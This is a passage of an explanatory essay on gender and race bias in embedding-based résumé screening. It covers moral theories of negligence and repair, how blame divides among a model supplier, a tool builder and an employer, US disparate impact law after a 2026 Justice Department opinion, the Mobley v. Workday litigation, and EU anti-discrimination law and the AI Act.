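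Stinson's clearest example of negligence is a 2016 paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The researchers seem not to have expected any harm, but there was plenty of published work on the failures of nineteenth-century eugenics and on bias in criminal justice. The Toronto school boards are a harder case, because it is debatable whether they should have foreseen the delay in hiring teachers and its effect on Chinese-Canadian pupils.

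Moreau connects negligence with disrespect, arguing that people who never check how their policy affects a disadvantaged group treat that group's interests as less important than their own. This extends the disrespect theory to many cases of unintended bias, and it fits Eidelson's own view that respect includes trying to find out what people's interests are. Cossette-Lefebvre, in *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, likewise combines negligence with structural disadvantage.

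If negligence makes the outcome wrong, however, a careful developer's tool wrongs nobody, even when just as many women lose interviews because of it. It seems better to use negligence to judge blame and to judge the outcome separately. In comments on Moreau's book, Estlund considers how someone can be wronged even though no one acted wrongly. If that is possible, a careful developer's tool could still wrong these women.

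An auditor can look for signs of neglect without knowing what the developers intended. The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they look for evidence of this in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the earlier screening example, the tool shortlisted 10 unqualified men and missed 10 qualified ones, a ratio of 1. It shortlisted 3 unqualified women and missed 23 qualified ones, a ratio of 0.13. Its decisions therefore gave much less weight to missing a qualified woman than to missing a qualified man. This difference is only initial evidence of unfairness, because having too little data about women could also produce it.

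What a developer should have known about bias depends on when they built the system. When word2vec appeared in 2013, few engineers had reason to suspect that word vectors contained stereotypes that would affect hiring. The Word Embedding Association Test, which measures such stereotypes, has been public since 2016, and a large audit showed in 2024 that names can change which résumés are shortlisted. A developer is negligent if they build a résumé search tool today without testing whether swapping the names on a few hundred résumés changes the results.

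A developer who knows that her model is likely to disadvantage some group has a duty to test it, even if she cannot predict which group. One commercial model favoured men and others favoured women, so she could not have known which group would be disadvantaged before testing.

A developer who carefully checked the finished tool and missed an effect that no researcher had yet demonstrated in current models, such as collapse, would deserve little blame. But a good result on the association test alone would be a weak defence, because researchers have known since 2020 that this test can fail to predict unequal outcomes.

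Wilful ignorance is worse than ordinary negligence. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that their tool seems to rank women too low, and the manager cancels the audit to avoid creating a record of the problem. She does not know that the tool is biased, but she knows that it may be and has chosen not to find out, which is close to recklessness. Eidelson's theory supports this view, since it holds that a false belief formed in good faith is less serious than one formed culpably. A firm that could not afford an audit is in a different position from one that feared the result, although it might still have been wrong to sell the tool untested.

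### Repair without blame

A duty to repair can exist without proof of fault. A company might have this duty, for example, because it helped cause the loss, because it profited from the tool, or because only it can correct the problem. On the most demanding theories of structural injustice, everyone has some responsibility to correct the injustice, while on others only some of those who contributed to it do. On both kinds of theory, people who did nothing blameworthy can have duties.

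Repair means preventing future losses, by changing the model, the tool or the way people use it, and making up for past ones, by finding the applicants who lost out and giving them another chance. Making up for past losses is difficult with distributional harm, because one cannot tell from a gap between groups which individuals lost out. An employer can rerun the search with a corrected tool and contact the people who would now reach the shortlist, but some will have found other jobs.

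In medicine, doctors can sometimes take an easier route and use the algorithm only for patients it serves well, leaving the rest to human experts. This does not work in a résumé search, because the candidates compete for the same interviews. A firm that ranked the men by machine and the women by hand would still have to find a way to compare the two lists.

A developer who learns of a bias and keeps selling the same model is no longer making an innocent mistake, whatever her original intentions were. Stinson found no evidence that YouTube's developers, when they optimised recommendations to keep people watching, expected them to promote extreme content, but there is evidence that the company was slow to act after it knew.

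### A supplier, a tool builder and an employer

Suppose a supplier sells a general embedding model. A second firm uses it to build a hiring tool, and an employer uses the tool to screen applicants. As in the earlier screening example, the tool picks 40 of the 50 qualified men but only 27 of the 50 qualified women. If it picked qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, 13 more women would be shortlisted.

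Each company could have checked something different. The supplier could have measured gender associations and leakage in the vectors, but it could not have known what its customers would build. The tool builder could have swapped names and compared the tool's recall for men and women. The employer could have compared the shares of male and female applicants on the shortlist, a check that needs no knowledge of embeddings.

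The following table lists cases that differ in what the developers knew and did. The judgements follow from the distinction between negligence and recklessness, and some are debatable.

| Version | Supplier | Tool builder | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is 2014, and no one has published a test for bias in embeddings | Not to blame | Little blame, unless it had the data to compare outcomes | Negligent if it never looked at its own shortlists |
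| 2. It is 2026, and none of the three runs any test | Negligent | Negligent, and most to blame | Negligent |
| 3. The supplier reports a gender skew and warns against use in hiring, but the builder ignores the warning | Little or no blame | Reckless | Negligent if it asked for no evidence |
| 4. The supplier finds the skew and hides it; the tool passes the builder's careful tests, and the employer checks its first shortlist | Reckless | Little or no blame | Not to blame |
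| 5. No one tests the tool, but the employer notices the gap and keeps the tool because it wants fewer women | Negligent | Negligent | Discriminates deliberately |

The second version is probably the most realistic. In that version, the tool builder is most to blame because it chose the use and could test the result. This does not excuse the other two, because all three companies can be fully responsible for their own failure to check. If blame were a fixed sum divided among them, a company could reduce its share just by adding another contractor to the chain.

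The same 13 places on the shortlist are missing in all five versions, so someone who judges by harm would find them equally wrong. A structural theory leads to much the same conclusion if the tool adds to women's existing disadvantage. On Eidelson's narrow definition, only the employer in the fifth version discriminates, although the negligent companies may still show disrespect. Negligence is also wrong on Moreau's theory, so the theory covers the second version, but it can't easily account for the first if all three companies took reasonable care. Under the definition in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, the tool in the fourth version is not biased, because its users did what they should. That seems wrong, since the women lost places and the supplier knew of the defect.

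The theories divide differently if the tool passes over 13 qualified men instead. The men lose as much as the women did, so the two cases are equally wrong under a theory that counts only individual losses. Under a structural theory, the second case is less wrong, because men as a group do not have lower standing in most workplaces. Many people will want to say that the 13 men also have a complaint, which is easier to explain by the unfair loss of an opportunity than by social hierarchy.

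The theories differ less over what should happen next. Once the gap is known, the employer should stop relying on the ranking and reconsider the rejected applicants, because it holds their applications and controls the interviews. The tool builder should fix the tool and tell its other customers. The supplier should tell everyone who uses the model in hiring, and offer a better version if it can make one. Even in the first version, where perhaps nobody was at fault, it would be unfair to leave the whole loss with the applicants, who had no say in choosing the tool and no way to test it. Companies that were at fault should pay more of the cost, and the supplier in the fourth version should pay most of it.

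## Does the intent of developers matter in law?

In US employment law, intent determines which kind of claim a rejected applicant can bring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as setting a search tool to skip women's résumés. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral affects groups unequally without justification, and applicants have traditionally not had to prove intent.

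Most of the biases that hiring audits have found in embeddings would count as disparate impact. Since June 2026, the federal government has maintained that disparate impact law covers only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

### From Griggs to the three-step test

The government set out its position in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. Its history of disparate-impact liability begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company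 because Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon company with mostly non-white workers in its cannery and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Court held that these figures proved nothing by themselves and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. It also made the workers responsible for disproving the company's business justification. Congress moved that burden to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but kept the need to identify a specific practice. A case now has three steps:

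1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

### An embedding search in court

In the earlier screening example, the tool picked 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so women's selection rate was 60% of men's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose the tool ranks résumés by their embeddings and a rejected woman sues the employer.

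She must first show that the search caused the gap, rather than something else, such as a degree requirement the employer applied beforehand. Her expert could rerun the search without names, pronouns and titles. If it then picked 43 men and 37 women, the gap would fall from 20 places to 6, which would be good evidence that those signals caused most of it. A skewed result on the association test would be much weaker evidence, because such results often don't predict outcomes. But her expert can't rerun the search until a court orders the employer or its supplier to hand over the data.

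The employer must then justify the search. The EEOC and three other agencies issued guidelines in 1978 that recognise three kinds of evidence for a selection method:

- its scores correlate with performance at work;
- its content represents important parts of the job;
- it measures characteristics that the job requires.

A high cosine similarity between a résumé and a job advert shows only that the two texts are similar. The employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance, but it would not know how the rejected applicants would have performed. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC until the change of administration, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old legal question of whether a device measures what the job requires suits résumé scoring well.

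If the employer justifies the search, the applicant can propose deleting signs of gender from the résumés before embedding them. In the test on synthetic profiles, this made the shortlists fairer and more accurate. She would still need to show that it works as well for this employer's jobs.

She might also argue disparate treatment. Title VII forbids decisions made "because of" sex, and courts ask whether the outcome would have been different without that trait. A counterfactual test addresses almost the same question. However, disparate treatment also requires a discriminatory motive, and a name is only a sign of a person's sex. An employer that knows about the gap does not necessarily intend it, since intent means choosing a practice at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely despite that effect. This standard is narrower than the moral view that knowingly keeping a biased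 tool is reckless.

### The opinion of June 2026

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact law is constitutional as her agency applies it. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel answered that it is not.

The argument starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. Almost every hiring practice has unequal results for some group, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to adjust their decisions by race. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful disparate treatment.

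To avoid a conflict with the Constitution, the Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII as covering only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of the Voting Rights Act. The office then makes three "corrections" to the EEOC's approach.

| Issue | What the opinion requires | Consequence for an embedding search |
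|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The practice only has to be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related | The employer could argue that matching résumés to adverts is plainly sensible, without any study of job performance |
| Cause | The applicant must identify the specific practice and give facts showing that it caused the gap, starting with her first complaint | She needs evidence about a tool that she has not been able to inspect |
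| Alternatives | The applicant must prove that another practice has less impact and works equally well, including on cost | The employer could dispute results that come from synthetic profiles |

Under these rules, most unintended embedding bias would probably not lead to liability. But the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an alternative with no disadvantages is evidence of intent. An employer could therefore lose if an applicant proved that deleting names costs almost nothing and gives equally good shortlists. If the cost or quality were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

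The opinion could also make reducing bias legally risky. It treats even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that chose an embedding model because it shortlisted more Black applicants might face a claim from white applicants. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which makes employers liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

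Some ways of reducing bias look legally safer than others. Deleting names treats every résumé alike, and the opinion lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be job-related. Adding points to women's scores is much riskier, because the 1991 Act separately forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. Linear erasure falls between the two, because developers need group labels to calculate the formula but then apply the same formula to everyone. It is unclear how a court would classify it.

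The Office of Legal Counsel also maintains that disparate impact law protects majority groups equally. If it is right, the 13 qualified men in the reversed version of the earlier example would have the same claim as the women, whatever a structural theory of discrimination implies about them. This matters in practice because some embedding models favour women's names.

### The replies

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the disparate impact standard is in the text of the statute and does not require racial proportionality. They also object that the opinion offers no evidence that the standard forces employers to discriminate. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, warns in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer*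 (2026) that the corrections would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

State officials also responded in September 2026, when the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) announced guidance on the rights that remain in force. The full text, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, calls disparate impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool. The attorneys general argue that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress has passed, and that examining unequal effects can expose disguised intent and unconscious prejudice.

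The critics describe current law more accurately. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, and the three-step test in the 1991 Act does not mention intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be so, but the Court did not base its decision on a hidden motive. *Callais* supports the opinion better, because it suggests that today's Supreme Court might read an intent requirement into Title VII as well.

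### What the opinion changes now

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's law firm commentary *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Courts can reject it, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that it cannot shield employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its results because of the opinion could still lose in court.

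The EEOC had already stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact. An internal EEOC memorandum then told staff to close pending cases by 30 September and send the applicants letters giving them 90 days to sue, according to JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*. Applicants therefore keep their rights but lose a public agency that could investigate for them. The loss is serious in embedding cases because they require data and expert analysis that few rejected applicants can afford.

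The EEOC does not appear to have withdrawn the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, but that month the National Law Review described withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines as only planned. The furthest step reported is a White House review, mentioned by Law360. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that withdrawal would not end disparate impact claims. Employers would lose a familiar framework for checking their practices, and applicants' lawyers would still use statistics.

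State laws increasingly differ. *Beyond the EEOC* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York have kept or expanded disparate impact liability. New Jersey's rules have been in force since December 2025 and explicitly cover automated decision tools, according to the law firm Clark Hill. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

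Texas has taken the opposite approach. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. According to the National Law Review, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A developer who never tested an embedding model for bias could therefore avoid liability under this law, even if failing to test was morally negligent.

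### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case concerns whether the supplier of a hiring tool can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment software. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that he was rejected every time, often immediately or in the middle of the night, and that he inferred the rejections were automated. He sued Workday in February 2023, and other applicants have since joined him.

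Title VII mainly regulates employers, and Workday would not have employed these applicants. In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent of its customers if they had delegated part of their hiring authority to its software, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. The ruling relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much decision-making authority it had, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

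The latest reported ruling on the claims came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe what Judge Rita Lin decided:

- **California law.** The applicants can sue under the state's employment discrimination law even if they live elsewhere, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. As an agent, Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.
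- **Disability.** One applicant can argue that the software screened people out by proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.
- **Dismissed claims.** The judge rejected a new race claim by an Asian American applicant and a new theory that Workday is liable as an employer for its own hiring. Both went beyond the amendments she had allowed.

The disability claim is a legal counterpart of leakage. The case also includes disparate impact claims about race, sex and age. These claims do not require proof that Workday's developers meant to exclude anyone.

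The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed it to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The court found that the applicants had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

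The June 2026 opinion does not cover age, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. But Workday has argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive notes, while the district court hearing Mobley's case rejected it in a 2017 case.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions, and argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The case concerns three features. Two companies built them, and each customer switches them on and configures them. The hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. If Workday wins,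 the applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually, which would be far more expensive.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools disadvantage any group. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that the rulings on Workday's motions to dismiss decided only whether the applicants would have a case if their allegations were true. The applicants still have to show that the tools assessed them and caused unequal results. Workday denies the claims and told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications. Even if it does, the tools could still disadvantage a group, because a list of qualifications can also reveal protected traits. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares résumés with job postings as an embedding search does, but public accounts of the case do not establish that it uses embeddings.

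### European Union law

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination even when it is unintentional. Under Directive 2006/54, which covers sex discrimination at work, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Other directives apply similar rules to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *Dekker* (1990), which concerned an employer that refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant, the EU's Court of Justice held that even direct discrimination does not require proof of fault.

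The employer in the screening example would find this test harder to pass than the one in the June 2026 opinion. Ranking applications by similarity might help the employer sort them, but leaving the names in would hardly be necessary.

An applicant in the EU has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that once workers had shown that women earned less on average, an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An applicant could argue that an opaque ranking tool should be treated the same way. But she first needs figures about other applicants, and in *Meister* (2012) the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count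 as evidence against it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone has been harmed. It classifies systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The company that puts such a system on the market must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs, tell applicants that it is being used and assign competent people to oversee it.

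These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The directives on discrimination already apply. They also remain the main basis for compensation, because the AI Act regulates companies and does not give rejected applicants a claim for damages.

### The maker of a general embedding model

A company that supplies only a general embedding model has few specific legal duties to job applicants. Under the theory in Mobley's case, a supplier is liable if employers delegate hiring functions to it. A tool that rejects or recommends candidates may perform such a function, but a service that returns a list of numbers for any text probably does not. The supplier would be more likely to be liable if it also ranked applicants for employers or set the cut-off. The Texas law applies to both developers and deployers, but only if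 they intend to discriminate.

In the EU, the AI Act places most duties on the company that turns an embedding model into a hiring system. That company must have written agreements that require its component suppliers to provide the information and technical access it needs to comply. The model's maker would therefore have to help the company check for bias once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Suppliers of components released under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless the components are general-purpose AI models.

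Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Most embedding models probably fall outside this category because they produce only vectors, while the European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe general-purpose models as trained with a large amount of computation and able to generate text, speech, images or video. A language model that developers turned into an embedding model may still qualify.

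In the earlier example, the supplier that finds a gender skew and hides it is morally the most blameworthy of the three companies, but the tool builder or the employer would be easier to hold liable under US discrimination law. The supplier might still be liable to its customers for misleading them or breaking its contract. A hiring company can make such liability clearer by requiring the supplier to disclose its bias tests and report any faults it finds later.
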